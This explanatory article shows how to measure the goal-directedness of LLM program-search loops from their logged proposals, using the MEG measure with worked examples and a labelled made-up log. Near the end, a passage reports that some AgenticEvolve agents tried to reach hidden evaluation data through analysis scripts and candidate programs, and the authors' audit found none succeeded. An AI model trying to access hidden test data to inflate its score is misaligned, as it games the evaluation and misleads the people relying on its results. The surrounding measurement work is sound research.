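# Measuring how goal-directed a program-search loop is from the programs it proposes

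## Program-search loops and the idea of inferring a goal from behavior

In a program-search loop, a large language model writes programs, fixed code scores them, and the better programs go into the prompts for later attempts. Mathematicians and engineers use these loops to look for new constructions and faster algorithms. Each run leaves a record of between a dozen and around a million proposals, and an observer may wonder whether the loop is aiming for a high score, some other property of programs, or nothing in particular. Philosophers and AI safety researchers have studied this question for systems in general. One answer that lends itself to measurement is that a system is goal-directed to the extent that assuming it has a goal helps an observer predict its behavior.

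### One turn of the loop

*LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (Sander, 2026) describes Discovery Loop, a single script of roughly 400 lines that is about the simplest loop possible. The task is to fit N circles of any sizes into a square without overlaps and maximize the sum of their radii, for twelve values of N at once.

The script keeps one program, the current champion. Each turn, it builds a prompt from the champion's source code, the problem statement, a scoreboard for the twelve targets and a list of the last 12 ideas with their outcomes. The language model returns one idea in words and one complete replacement program. The script runs the new program on every target, with a limit of 120 seconds each, and a separate checker verifies the packings and recomputes the sums. If the total beats the champion's, the new program becomes champion. Otherwise the script discards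 it and keeps only a line about it in the history.

On the fourth turn, for example, the model proposed starting from hexagonal lattices, the total rose from 59.66 to 59.90, and the script kept the program. On the sixth, it proposed removing part of a packing and rebuilding it, which did not improve on 59.96, so the script discarded the program. The log's 15 entries are the seed program, eight new champions, five rejects and one reply without usable code.

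Larger systems have the same parts. The proposer is the language model that writes the next candidate program. The selector is the rule that picks which stored programs go into the proposer's prompt (in Discovery Loop there is only one to pick). The evaluator is the fixed code that runs a candidate and returns its score. The search log records every prompt, every proposal (including those that failed or were rejected), and every evaluation in a run.

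FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system, keeps a large population of programs in place of one champion. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, split that population into "islands" that evolve separately. The selector picks an island at random and then draws two programs from it. To do so it first groups the island's programs into clusters with identical scores on every test input, and picks cluster i with probability

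```
P(i) = exp(s_i / T) / sum over all clusters j of exp(s_j / T)
```

where s_i is the cluster's score and T is a "temperature" that sets how strongly the draw favors high scores. With two clusters that score 10 and 12, the better one comes up 88% of the time at T = 1 and 62% of the time at T = 4. Within a cluster, the selector favors shorter programs.

The two programs then go into the prompt in order of score, the weaker with the suffix "v0" and the stronger with "v1". After them comes the header of an empty function, "v2", for the model to complete. The model therefore receives the ranking but not the scores. The evaluator runs the completed function on a set of inputs and combines the scores, for instance by averaging them. FunSearch discards programs that exceed the time or memory limit or produce invalid output, and stores all others, even poor ones. Every four hours it wipes the half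 of the islands whose best programs score lowest and restarts each from the best program of a surviving island. Its best-known result, found in only four of 140 runs, is a set of 512 points in an eight-dimensional grid with no three in a line, larger than any such set known before.

Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, the successor to FunSearch, in *AlphaEvolve* (2025). It has the same loop of prompt builder, language models, evaluators and program database, but it edits whole codebases, while FunSearch evolved a single function. It also stores programs more selectively, and only top-ranked correct ones return to the database, according to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026). OpenEvolve is a similar open-source system. In each turn, according to *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026), its selector samples a parent and several reference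 programs from the current island, and the model modifies the parent in a single request. OpenEvolve's archive uses MAP-Elites, a grid whose cells represent features such as program complexity. A program keeps its cell until a higher-scoring program with similar features replaces it.

These divisions are becoming less clear. In the system that Peng and colleagues built themselves, each island has its own language model agent, which holds one long conversation and runs its own experiments between evaluations. The agent can also pick an archived program to continue from, so the proposer now does part of the selector's job.

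### Predicting a system by its goal

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, described three ways a person playing chess against a computer could predict its next move. The player could trace the machine's electrical state (the physical stance), which would work in principle but be hopeless in practice. A player who had the program could follow its instructions (the design stance). Or the player could suppose that the machine has the goal of winning and certain information about the board, and work out the best move given both (the intentional stance). Dennett thought the best chess computers of his day were already too complex for the first two, so only the third was of practical use to an opponent.

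He thought the choice of stance was pragmatic and that a player could switch between stances at will. He justified attributing a goal to the computer by the predictions this yields, without claiming that the computer really has desires.

The design stance is enough to predict most parts of a program-search loop. Anyone can read the FunSearch selector's formula and compute the odds of each draw. The formula favors high scores because its designers wrote it that way, so inferring from the log that the selector pursues the score would add nothing to what the code already shows. But the proposer is a language model, and nobody can tell from its weights which program it will write next, so attributing a goal to it might help predict its proposals.

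Some people will object that the goal belongs to the person who set up the run. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, accepts this objection for calculators and compilers but rejects it for AI agents, and wants "goal" and "belief" defined precisely enough that both can be measured. The objection is stronger than usual for program-search loops, because a person chose the evaluator and, in FunSearch, the model's weights stay frozen throughout the run. Dennett expected the intentional stance to be useful for unfamiliar creatures if natural selection had shaped them. In FunSearch, selection shapes the stored programs but doesn't change the model that writes them.

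Romera-Paredes and colleagues believe that their model makes little use of context about the problem, and prefer to see it as a source of varied, syntactically correct programs with an occasional interesting idea. The best score in a loop around such a model would still rise, because the archive keeps programs that score well by chance. A rising best score is therefore weak evidence that the model is goal-directed. Final results can be even weaker evidence. Discovery Loop beat ten published circle-packing records, but Sander's table shows that the seed program had already beaten all ten before the model proposed anything.

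### Scoring a prediction

Comparing predictions requires a scale. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's idea into a numerical measure and illustrates it with a mouse in the middle of a small grid. Cheese is equally likely to be to the left or to the right, and the mouse goes toward it 80% of the time.

A utility function assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for more preferred outcomes. The mouse's utility is +1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it does not. A policy gives the probability that a system takes each option in each situation. Under its policy, the mouse goes toward the cheese with probability 0.8 and away from it with probability 0.2, whichever side the cheese is on.

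The score of a prediction is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what then happened. A forecaster who says "80% toward the cheese" scores ln 0.8 = −0.22 when the mouse goes that way and ln 0.2 = −1.61 when it does not. If the mouse goes toward the cheese 80% of the time, the average is −0.50 per move. A perfect forecaster would score 0. A forecaster with no idea what the mouse wants says 50% every time and scores ln 0.5 = −0.69. Assuming that the mouse wants cheese therefore improves the average by 0.19. MacDermott and colleagues define maximum-entropy goal-directedness (MEG) as this improvement over random choice.

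Logarithms are convenient because the gains add up over a series of choices, so a small gain per choice can become strong evidence in a long log. If the mouse goes toward the cheese on 80 of 100 moves, the total gain is about 19, and the whole sequence is about 230 million times more probable under the cheese hypothesis than under coin-flipping.

Entropy measures how unpredictable a policy's actions are to a forecaster who knows the policy exactly. It is the average log-probability with the sign reversed. It is 0.50 for this mouse, 0.69 for a mouse that moves at random and zero for one that always goes to the cheese. These values are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Base-2 logarithms give bits, and one bit, the information in a fair coin flip, is 0.69 nats. The mouse's 0.19 nats are therefore 0.28 bits.

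### Which goal, and how much of one

Inverse reinforcement learning is the older field that infers goals from behavior. Its practitioners look for the utility function that fits best. MacDermott and colleagues want to know how well a utility function fits, and the two can come apart. Take a mouse that flips a coin at every step and happens to go toward the cheese on 11 of 20 moves. Between liking cheese and having no preference, liking cheese fits better, so a search for the best goal returns it. The gain in prediction is 0.005 nats per move, which is close to nothing. (Orseau and colleagues, whose work MacDermott and colleagues call the most closely related to theirs, compare an "agent" account of a system with a "device" account that has no goal in it.)

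If the proposals track the evaluator's score, then for a given prompt the model should put more probability on edits that would score well than on edits that would score badly. Knowing the evaluator should also help an observer predict the next proposal.

But the proposals may instead track something that is only correlated with the score. In *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search*, Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues (2026) used OpenEvolve to find grids of zeros and ones with as many ones as possible and no forbidden pattern. Their evaluator doubles the count of ones when a grid ties the best so far and quadruples it when a grid beats the best, so a valid grid with 116 ones earns 464 points if the record is 115 and 232 if it is 116 (plus a small bonus for a second grid). "More points" and "more ones" are therefore different utility functions, though they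 agree most of the time. Bhan and colleagues also discouraged the model from falling back on pure random search, an aim that is not part of the scoring formula. If the proposals avoid random search, that instruction may explain it better than the score does.

What the user wants is another candidate for the loop's goal, and it may also differ from the score. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts working with AlphaEvolve spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that steered the system toward valid solutions.

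The remaining possibility is that the proposals reflect only the model's habits. In that case, the model makes the same kinds of edits that it makes to any code, and the evaluator sorts them afterwards. The best evidence so far comes from *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026), which collected 121 runs from four systems, including OpenEvolve, with 10,672 distinct programs, and labeled every edit by type. Two of its findings look like habit. First, the most common edits were changes to numerical settings, although the rarer structural changes and efficiency improvements were more strongly associated with score gains (odds ratios of 1.55 and 1.61). Second, in the median run, about 30% of the lines that the model added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the same line of descent.

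Other results in the same paper cast some doubt on that reading. On the mathematical tasks, an automatic tuner that adjusted only the numerical settings of one mid-run program, with 24 evaluations, matched or beat the run's final best in 13 of 15 cases. Adjusting numbers is therefore a sensible way to pursue the score. Pelleriti and colleagues also took 36 moments at which a run had reached a new best and sent each original prompt to a model ten more times. The replays almost never reproduced the same program, but in the median case they recovered 76% of its score. That could be a sign that the model was aiming at the score, but it could also come from copying, since the prompt already contained good programs. In one of the cases they describe, the replays reverted to the parent program and scored 96% of the original. These statistics don't include a comparison with what the same model would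 have written if the score had made no difference to it.

None of the works cited here reports a goal-directedness score for a program-search log, though Pelleriti and colleagues come closest. Researchers have tested the measures mainly on small gridworlds and similar toy problems. MacDermott and colleagues describe their experiments as small-scale, and their notebook is for tabular problems, in which one can list every state and action. The mouse has only two moves, whereas a proposer can write any program that fits in its output, and the log records only the one it wrote.

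## Turning a search log into choices, alternatives and outcomes

The mouse in the grid is an easy case because it chooses left or right, can see where the cheese is, and either gets it or doesn't. Before calculating anything, someone with a search log has to decide what is making the choices, what its options are, what it can see, and what counts as a result. They also have to decide how far ahead the system might be planning.

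### Who decides

The selector is the easiest part of a loop to measure and the least informative. MEG compares behavior with a policy that noisily pursues a utility function, choosing each option with probability proportional to exp(beta × utility). Beta, the rationality parameter, sets how sharply the policy favors better options, and at zero every option is equally likely. The FunSearch selector chooses clusters of programs with exactly this formula, using the score as the utility and 1/T as beta. MEG therefore fits the selector perfectly, but the beta it returns is a setting the designers chose.

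That setting also moves during a run. Romera-Paredes and colleagues give the temperature as

```
T = T0 × (1 − (n mod N) / N)
```

where n is the number of programs on the island and T0 and N are constants. Take the earlier example of two clusters that score 10 and 12, and suppose that T0 is 4 and N is 1,000. When the count starts, T is 4 and the gain over random choice is 0.03 nats. At 750 programs T is 1 and the gain is 0.33. At 999 programs the selector practically always draws the better cluster, and the gain is 0.69, the most that two options allow. One program later T is back at 4. The measured goal-directedness has risen more than twentyfold and collapsed again because a counter went round.

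*Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (Gupta, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenEvolve as usually drawing the parent from the K best programs so far and occasionally from the full history. But the OpenEvolve run in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) chose parents with an exponential formula like FunSearch's, applied to a utility that was 70% fitness and 30% recency. A measure applied to that selector would show a preference for recent programs because someone set the recency weight to 0.3. The selection rule can differ between runs of the same software, so an observer should take it from the configuration of the run being measured.

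*ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) offers several selection rules. One ranks the programs and makes the probability of selection proportional to rank^(−α). With ten programs and α = 1, it selects the best program 34% of the time. Another rule weights each program by a performance term multiplied by 1/(1 + number of children). The performance term is 0.5 for a program at the median score and approaches 1 for programs far above it. A median program without children therefore has a weight of 0.5, while a top program with three children has a weight of at most 0.25, so the selector picks the median program at least twice as often. An observer who tested only the score as a goal would conclude that this selector was nearly aimless or even favored lower scores.

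*Contrastive Concept-Tree Search for LLM-Assisted Algorithm Discovery* (2026) gives a general definition of parent selection as a probability distribution over subsets of the archive. This distribution is a policy, and the loop's code defines it explicitly.

The proposer has no such written policy, so it is the natural choice of decider, but it may be more than one model. ShinkaEvolve samples from a pool of language models and shifts the odds toward those whose programs have brought the largest improvements. If the average gain rises during such a run, the reason may be that the mix of models changed, even though no single model behaved differently. The log should therefore record which model wrote each proposal.

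Treating the whole loop as the decider makes sense if only its output matters. But almost any working loop will then look goal-directed, because fixed code has filtered its stored programs by score. The result will also depend on details of that code. Gupta and colleagues tested 30 variants of the code around the model, running four models on three mathematical tasks for a total of more than 3.1 million proposals. No variant was reliably best across the twelve combinations of model and task.

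### What counts as an option

A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (word pieces) can write roughly 10^2,349 different texts of 500 tokens, and almost none of them run as programs. If the options were all possible texts, a forecaster who assumed only that the proposer writes valid Python would predict its choices far better than chance, and the score would hardly affect the comparison.

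One remedy is to sort proposals into a few types of edit, as Pelleriti and colleagues did, then count how often each type occurs and measure its average gain. Users of these systems seem to think in similar terms. For *EvoMaestro*, Liang, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight engineers and researchers as they looked through a 50-program ShinkaEvolve run. The participants said they could not tell from raw code and scores what strategy a program used, and two of them found the short descriptions attached to the edits the most helpful information on the screen.

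The proposer must be free to choose between the types. ShinkaEvolve has three kinds of edit: changes to marked passages, full rewrites and combinations of two programs. These are unsuitable as types because the framework picks the kind before the model writes anything, so their frequencies give no information about the model.

Grouping also loses information, because a good change of algorithm and a bad one count as the same option. The number of groups limits the result too. With four types, the largest possible gain over random choice is ln 4 = 1.39 nats per proposal, and with eight it is 2.08, so values from studies with different categories cannot be compared directly.

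The other remedy keeps whole programs as the options but limits them to a finite set. For each prompt in the log, the observer samples nine more programs, runs them through the evaluator and compares the logged program with them. This preserves differences in quality between programs of the same type, but a log of 200 proposals requires writing and evaluating 1,800 more programs.

If the nine alternatives come from the same model with the same prompt and settings, the logged program is just a tenth draw. Ignoring ties, it has a one-in-ten chance of being the best, however goal-directed the model is. Such alternatives show how much the proposals vary, but detecting a preference requires alternatives from another source, such as a score-blind proposer, which is the same model with all scores removed from its prompts.

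Some loops, such as FunSearch, already sample several programs per prompt. The simplest variant that Gupta and colleagues tested made 16 children per parent with the smaller models. Sixteen samples are enough to estimate roughly how often each type of program appears. A type with a true share of 30% would appear about five times, give or take two.

*TurboEvolve* (Yang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) asks a model for several candidates in a single response, with a probability for each. This makes alternatives even easier to collect, but the paper does not assume that the candidates are independent, and it uses the stated probabilities only to encourage variety. The prompt also demands distinct programs, so the list can understate a model's habits. For example, a model that would tune constants in seven of ten separate replies may do so only once or twice in a list of five.

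So edit types are the better starting point for an existing log. Sampling alternatives is worth the extra effort when the question is whether the proposer favors better programs within an edit type.

### What the proposer sees, and what to record

A policy gives the probability of each choice in each situation, and the proposer's situation is its prompt. In Discovery Loop, as Sander describes it, the scoreboard in the prompt lists the best published value for each target, the loop's own best and the result of the last run. The prompt does not include the code of rejected programs, so the model can return to one only by writing it again from the one-line idea.

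Prompts also contain instructions and feedback whose effects could be mistaken for the model's own preferences. ShinkaEvolve's template includes an instruction to make targeted improvements rather than rewrite the whole program. In an example from OpenEvolve's documentation, the next prompt includes a language model's comment that the code is correct but could use better variable names. If the model renames variables in its next proposal, it is following that advice. Peng and colleagues switched off an OpenEvolve setting that suggests simplifying any program longer than 500 characters, because it would have steered the search toward shorter code. An observer who had only the programs from a run with the default setting might mistake brevity for a hidden goal.

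OpenEvolve's prompts also give scores to only four decimal places, which is too few to show the proposer that an edit gained 0.00001. For all these reasons, the log needs to include the exact text of each prompt.

Besides the score, the log should at least record whether each program ran, how long it took, how long its text is and how much it differs from earlier programs. Many systems already compute some of these. OpenEvolve can sort programs by code length, structural diversity and memory use, and ShinkaEvolve compares each new program with those on its island using embeddings (lists of numbers that summarize a text). Researchers cannot later identify an outcome as a goal if it was never recorded, and the choice of outcome variables can change how goal-directed a system appears.

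When a program fails, it is safer to record validity as a separate outcome and leave the score blank than to enter a zero. The open-source system described in *CodeEvolve* (2025) gives failed programs a fitness of zero, which is harmless if every valid score is positive. But in Peng and colleagues' equation-discovery runs, fitness is the error with a minus sign, so zero is a perfect score. An observer who entered zeros for failures in those runs would rank them above every valid program with any error.

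A program's score can change between runs. Four of the 90 final heuristic programs in Peng and colleagues' experiments tuned their own parameters within a time limit when they started, so their scores depended on how busy the machine was. On re-evaluation, one of the four scores changed by less than 0.001 and the other three did not change. An observer who wants to interpret small gains should still run a sample of programs twice.

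A proposal's gain can be measured against its parent or against the best program so far. The two gains are the same in Discovery Loop, but in a loop with a large population, a program can improve greatly on a weak parent and still be far from the best program. The improvement on the parent is then closer to what the proposer contributed. Gains also shrink as a run goes on, so an edit type that is common late in a run will look less useful than it is. Sander's total, for example, rose by 0.57 in the first five turns and by only 0.02 in the next nine.

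### Single choices and longer plans

The simplest model treats each proposal as a separate choice. This fits most loops fairly well, because the proposer carries nothing from one request to the next except what the later prompt contains. The model fails when a worse program leads to a better one. Suppose one edit lowers the score by one point but makes possible a second edit that raises it by five. Considered alone, the first edit is evidence that the proposer isn't pursuing the score, even though the two edits together are evidence that it is.

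Such a detour can help only if the archive keeps the worse program. Discovery Loop keeps only the champion, so the detour is always wasted. FunSearch would store the worse program, but its selector would seldom draw it at a low temperature. Going by the storage rules in *ThetaEvolve* (2025), OpenEvolve can keep a worse program if its length or structure is unusual enough to put it in an empty cell of the grid.

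To allow for plans that take several turns, an observer can credit each proposal with the best score among its descendants over, say, the next ten turns. TTT-Discover, whose search rules Gupta and colleagues also tested, picks parents in a similar way, valuing each program by an estimate for the whole tree of programs descended from it. Crediting a proposal for its descendants, however, makes the result depend partly on the selector's later draws and on later luck. For a model without memory, evaluating single choices is the better default, with the longer horizon as a check.

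The default no longer works for AgenticEvolve, which Peng and colleagues published in October 2026. Its persistent agent can run up to ten experiments, called analyses, before it submits a program for formal evaluation, a step called a commit. The agent also sees the results of all its earlier work. When a conversation grows too long, the agent summarizes its current hypothesis and intended next step for its successor. Plans can therefore span many proposals, and some appear in the log in plain words.

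A single log entry can cover a lot of search, as one commit from a bin-packing run shows. The task is to place items that arrive one at a time into as few bins as possible. The agent generated 400 test sequences and found that bins with less than 20 units of space left, too little for any item, made up 58% of the waste. It then estimated how much waste to expect from a bin with any given amount of free space, built a placement rule on those estimates and tuned it on the same sequences. After ten analyses it committed the rule, which cut the excess over a theoretical minimum from 6.553% to 5.392% on the hidden test set. A log of commits would show only one change of algorithm with a good score, because the proposer had already done the trying and discarding that other loops record.

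The same search can appear in the log as many proposals or as none. On one equation-discovery problem, the programs needed a frequency that the automatic fitting could not find. When Peng and colleagues ran their system with analyses disabled, one agent tried frequencies by committing programs that used them, starting at commit 54 and reaching a sufficiently exact value at commit 107. With analyses allowed, two of the three agents scanned the frequencies privately and had the right equation in their first commit. If the unit of measurement is the commit, the first agent seems to have a strong habit of tuning constants and the other two none.

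Over the twelve equation problems, the agents with analyses made 316 commits in 4,939 model requests, about 16 requests per commit. Without analyses, they made 3,988 commits in 7,809 requests, about two per commit. The commit is a more practical unit of choice than the single tool call, because the evaluator assigns no score to calls that only read a file or print a number. Using commits works if the log includes the analyses that led to each one and if nobody compares the resulting values directly with those of a single-request proposer.

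The agent's choice of which archived program to build on also counts as one of its decisions. So does stopping, and 33 of the 36 agents with analyses ended the equation runs themselves, after 2 to 21 commits, by making no more tool calls. The agent's options extend beyond the program. Some agents tried to reach hidden data through their analysis scripts as well as through candidate programs, and a log of commits alone would omit the attempts made in scripts. According to the authors' audit, none of these attempts succeeded in the final runs. The 90 commits in a bin-packing run come from only three conversations, so they provide fewer than 90 independent observations.

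### Why the failures have to stay in

The usual picture of a run is a curve of the best score so far. Chance alone makes this curve rise, and the size of the effect is easy to calculate. Suppose that a proposer draws scores independently from one fixed distribution, without ties. The nth draw is a new record if it is the highest of the first n, and since each of the n is equally likely to be the highest, the probability is 1/n. The expected number of records in 1,000 draws is therefore

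```
1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/1000 ≈ 7.5
```

Pure chance would produce a curve with seven or eight steps over 1,000 proposals. Reading the steps as a sign of purpose is survivorship bias, because the observer considers only the proposals that set records.

More records than independent draws would give do not prove purpose either. Sander's log has 14 scored programs, counting the seed, and nine of them set a record, whereas independent draws would give 3.3 on average. But each of his proposals started from the current champion, so they were not independent draws. A proposer that flips a coin between an edit that adds one point and an edit that removes one has an average gain of zero, but in a loop that discards every loser, the best score still climbs by about 100 points in 200 turns. If the log held only the accepted programs, the average gain in it would be +1.

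Program databases omit many of the model's proposals. FunSearch drops programs that fail. ShinkaEvolve requests a new proposal when an edit is invalid and rejects near-copies before evaluation. OpenEvolve uses up a turn without an evaluation when the reply contains no valid edit. The log therefore has to record the model's raw replies before any of these filters. AgenticEvolve comes close, since its archive keeps every commit, including failed ones.

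Maxima can still be useful if each is taken over the same number of runs. Gupta and colleagues ran their simplest search up to 100 times per task and model. They then repeatedly drew five runs from that pool and tested whether the best of five runs of a more elaborate search beat the best of those drawn, so that luck helped both sides equally. The same design would work for a proposer, with runs of a goal-free proposer as the pool, but it would need many complete runs, while an analysis of individual proposals needs only one.

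### A constructed log of 200 proposals

The log below is a small, made-up example to illustrate the later calculations. The proposer is the decider, each of the 200 proposals is a separate choice, and there are four types of edit. The gain for each type is the average change in score from parent to proposal, including proposals the loop rejected. For simplicity, every prompt counts as the same situation.

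| Edit type | Proposals | Frequency | Mean score gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tune constants | 60 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Change algorithm | 100 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Tidy code | 20 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Rename | 20 | 0.1 | 0 |

The average gain is 0.3 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.3 points per proposal. A proposer that picked the four types equally often, with the same mean gains, would average 0.75. The constructed proposer favors the types with higher mean gains, but a fifth of its proposals are edits that gain nothing on average.

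Leaving out failures would hide that fifth. Renaming variables does not change what a program computes, so a database that kept only improvements would contain no renames. If it also left out the tidied programs, 160 proposals would remain. Changes of algorithm would make up 62.5% of them, and the average gain would be 1.6, even before the filter removed any unsuccessful edits of the other two types.

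The choice of categories can distort the result just as much. The proposer tunes constants 30% of the time, more than the 25% expected from random choice among four types. If the observer had split that type into raising and lowering constants, random choice among the five types would tune constants 40% of the time, and the same 60 proposals would suggest that the proposer avoids tuning.

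## Measuring how well the evaluator's score explains the proposals

MEG converts the constructed proposer's advantage over random choice (1.3 points per proposal compared with 0.75) into a gain in prediction. An observer who predicts the edit types from the score needs to know how reliably the proposer picks good edits, because a system can pursue a score and still often choose badly.

### From a goal to a forecast

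The simplest forecast is that the proposer always picks the edit type with the highest mean gain. This gives every other edit type a probability of zero, so if the proposer renames a single variable instead, the forecast's logarithmic score is minus infinity. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by allowing for every level of competence. For each average utility that some policy could attain, they take the most random policy that attains it, then keep whichever of these policies predicts the behavior best.

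In the constructed log, a proposer's average gain can range from 0 points, if it only tidies and renames, to 2 points, if it only changes algorithms. Many mixes of edits average 1.3 points. For example, a proposer could change the algorithm 65% of the time and tidy code the other 35%. The most random mix spreads its choices as evenly as an average of 1.3 allows. Tidying and renaming both gain nothing, so this mix gives them the same probability.

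Choosing the most random policy follows the principle of maximum entropy, which is to choose the distribution with the highest entropy among those consistent with what is known. Any other distribution would add an unjustified assumption. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) mentions a second justification, which suits a measure based on logarithms. If an adversary may pick the true distribution from the consistent ones, the maximum-entropy forecast has the smallest expected logarithmic loss.

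With Π_U as the set of these most random policies, one for each attainable average of the utility function U, the definition is

```
MEG_U(π) = max over π' in Π_U of
           E_π [ sum over decisions D of ( ln π'(D | Pa_D) − ln(1 / |dom(D)|) ) ]
```

Here π is the observed policy, Pa_D is the information available at decision D (for a proposer, the prompt), and |dom(D)| is the number of options. The first logarithm scores the goal-based forecast, and the second scores the uniform guess. E_π is the average over what the system does.

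For a single choice, the most random policy with a given average utility always has the exponential form that the FunSearch selector uses:

```
π_β(d | s) = exp(β × E[U | d, s]) / sum over options d' of exp(β × E[U | d', s])
```

Physicists call this a Boltzmann distribution. As β increases from zero, its average utility rises from that of random choice toward the best attainable value, while negative values of β favor the worse options. Searching through all levels of competence therefore only requires searching for a single value of β.

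For the mouse, the utilities are +1 and −1, so the model assigns probability 1 / (1 + exp(−2β)) to going toward the cheese. This equals 0.8 when exp(2β) = 4, so β = ln 2 ≈ 0.69. At this β, MEG is 0.19 nats, as in the earlier example. A mouse that always goes to the cheese has an infinite β and a MEG of 0.69 nats.

### Where the fit stops

Suppose that all the logged choices come from the same situation, with average utility ū. The model's average log-probability for them is

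```
L(β) = β × ū − ln Z(β),   where Z(β) = sum over options d of exp(β × u_d)
```

The derivative of the first term is ū, the observed mean utility. The derivative of ln Z(β) is the mean utility under the model's probabilities. The slope of L is therefore the observed mean minus the model's mean. Raising β improves the forecast if the model's mean is too low, and lowering it helps if the mean is too high. The fit stops where the two means are equal.

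There is only one such point. The second derivative is minus the variance of utility under the model, which is never positive, so the curve has a single peak and no lesser peaks where a search could get stuck. MacDermott and colleagues use the same slope when there are many decisions, and their Algorithm 1 climbs it step by step:

```
start with some β and a step size α
repeat until β settles:
    compute the model policy for β
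    g = observed mean utility − mean utility under the model policy
    β = β + α × g
return the average log-probability under the model policy − that under uniform choice
```

For the constructed log with a step size of 1, the search can start at β = 0, where the model averages 0.75 points. This is 0.55 below 1.3, so β becomes 0.55. The model now averages 1.15, so β moves to 0.70, then to 0.75 and 0.76, and settles at about 0.767. For perfectly optimal behavior, β grows without limit and the algorithm never finishes, but this hardly matters in practice. For example, the forecast for the mouse that always goes to the cheese is within 0.02 nats of perfect at β = 2.

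### The constructed log

At β = 0.767, the model's forecast is close to the logged shares.

| Edit type | Mean score gain | Logged share | Forecast | Uniform guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tune constants | 1 | 30% | 24.5% | 25% |
| Change algorithm | 2 | 50% | 52.8% | 25% |
| Tidy code | 0 | 10% | 11.4% | 25% |
| Rename | 0 | 10% | 11.4% | 25% |

Z is 8.79, so the average log-probability is 0.767 × 1.3 − ln 8.79 = −1.1765. A uniform guess scores −ln 4 = −1.3863. The difference is about 0.210 nats per proposal, or 0.30 bits, out of a possible 1.386 nats. As a geometric average, the forecast assigns a logged choice about 1.23 times the probability that a uniform guess does. Over 200 proposals the total gain is 42 nats, which is enough to reject a uniform guess.

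The MEG of 0.210 is modest because the proposer's choices are still very mixed. Even an observer who knew the four logged shares exactly would gain only 0.218 nats per proposal, so the score accounts for nearly all the regularity in the shares. The score can account for much less of the regularity in another log with the same MEG, because the fit depends on the log only through its mean gain. The proposer that changes algorithms 65% of the time and tidies 35% also has a β of 0.767 and a MEG of 0.210, but an observer who knew its shares would gain 0.739 nats. Most of its regularity, such as never tuning constants, is unrelated to the score. An observer should therefore compare the forecast with the logged shares as well as looking at the MEG.

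In a real log, frequency and usefulness are likely to match less well, which would lower MEG. Pelleriti and colleagues found that edits that added an outside software library had the highest odds of improving the score (odds ratio 3.58), yet only 104 of more than 10,000 recorded edits were labeled this way. Their figures can't be used directly in the formula, because an odds ratio measures how often an edit helps, while the formula needs the average gain. The library label was also the one on which their automatic judge agreed poorly with a human annotator. In addition, 67.4% of the edits had two or more labels, but the formula requires the proposer to choose exactly one option. Treating every combination of their nine labels as an option would raise the ceiling from 2.2 to 6.2 nats.

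The length of the log also matters. When only logged behavior is available, MacDermott and colleagues replace the exact policy with an average over that behavior and call the result an unbiased estimate. That is correct if β is fixed in advance. If an observer fits β to the same log, the estimate is slightly too high on average, because the fit also picks up chance patterns. For a proposer that chooses at random, the excess is about 1/(2n) nats in a log of n proposals. This is 0.0025 for 200 proposals, far below 0.210, but 0.036 for the 14 proposals in Sander's circle-packing run.

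The 0.210 is a gain only over uniform choice. A model that changes the algorithm in half of its edits, whether or not the code has been scored, would produce the same number.

### Forecasting several steps ahead

For sequences of decisions, MacDermott and colleagues use soft value iteration, a method from Ziebart's work on maximum causal entropy. It starts at the last decision n and works backward:

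```
Q_n(d | s) = E[ U_n | d, s ]
Q_t(d | s) = E[ U_t + (1/β) × ln( sum over d' of exp(β × Q_{t+1}(d' | s')) ) | d, s ]
π_t(d | s) = exp(β × Q_t(d | s)) / sum over d' of exp(β × Q_t(d' | s))
```

Q is the value of an option, including its consequences, and s' is the situation that follows. The logarithm of the sum is a "soft maximum" over the next options. It is close to the value of the best option if that option is much better than the rest, and somewhat higher if there are several good ones. At β = 0 the policy is uniform. MacDermott and colleagues prove that each attainable average utility has exactly one most random policy, and that this policy has the form given here.

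The detour from the earlier discussion of plans is an edit that lowers the score by one point but makes possible a second edit that raises it by five. The alternative is a neutral edit, which leaves the score unchanged and leads only to a choice between two more neutral edits. With β = 1, the options after the detour are worth 5 and 0, and their soft maximum is ln(e^5 + 1) = 5.01, so the detour is worth 5.01 − 1 = 4.01. The options after the neutral edit are worth 0 and 0, and their soft maximum is ln 2 = 0.69. The model therefore takes the detour with a probability of 96%. If it compared only the immediate score changes, −1 and 0, the probability would be 27%.

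The word "causal" means that the forecast may not use later information. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) requires each action to depend only on past states, not future ones. In a search log, the forecast for proposal 40 may use the prompt for proposal 40 but not the scores that came afterward. Causal entropy also measures only the randomness of the decisions. Gleave and Toyer point out that maximizing the entropy of whole histories would also count the randomness of the environment, which would bias the model toward actions with uncertain results. In a program-search loop, that randomness would include the selector's draws and any noise in the evaluator. The model would then predict more risky rewrites merely because their results are uncertain.

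### Units, limits and influence

MacDermott and colleagues prove that adding a constant to the utility function, or multiplying it by any nonzero number, doesn't change MEG. If the evaluator reported every score in tenths of a point, the constructed gains would be 10, 20, 0 and 0. The fitted β would fall to 0.0767, but the forecast would stay the same and MEG would still be 0.210. β by itself therefore doesn't measure goal-directedness, and comparing it between two evaluators is meaningless.

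For single choices, all the options at one prompt have the same parent, so the parent's score cancels from the formula. The observer will get the same forecast using either the new program's score or the gain over the parent.

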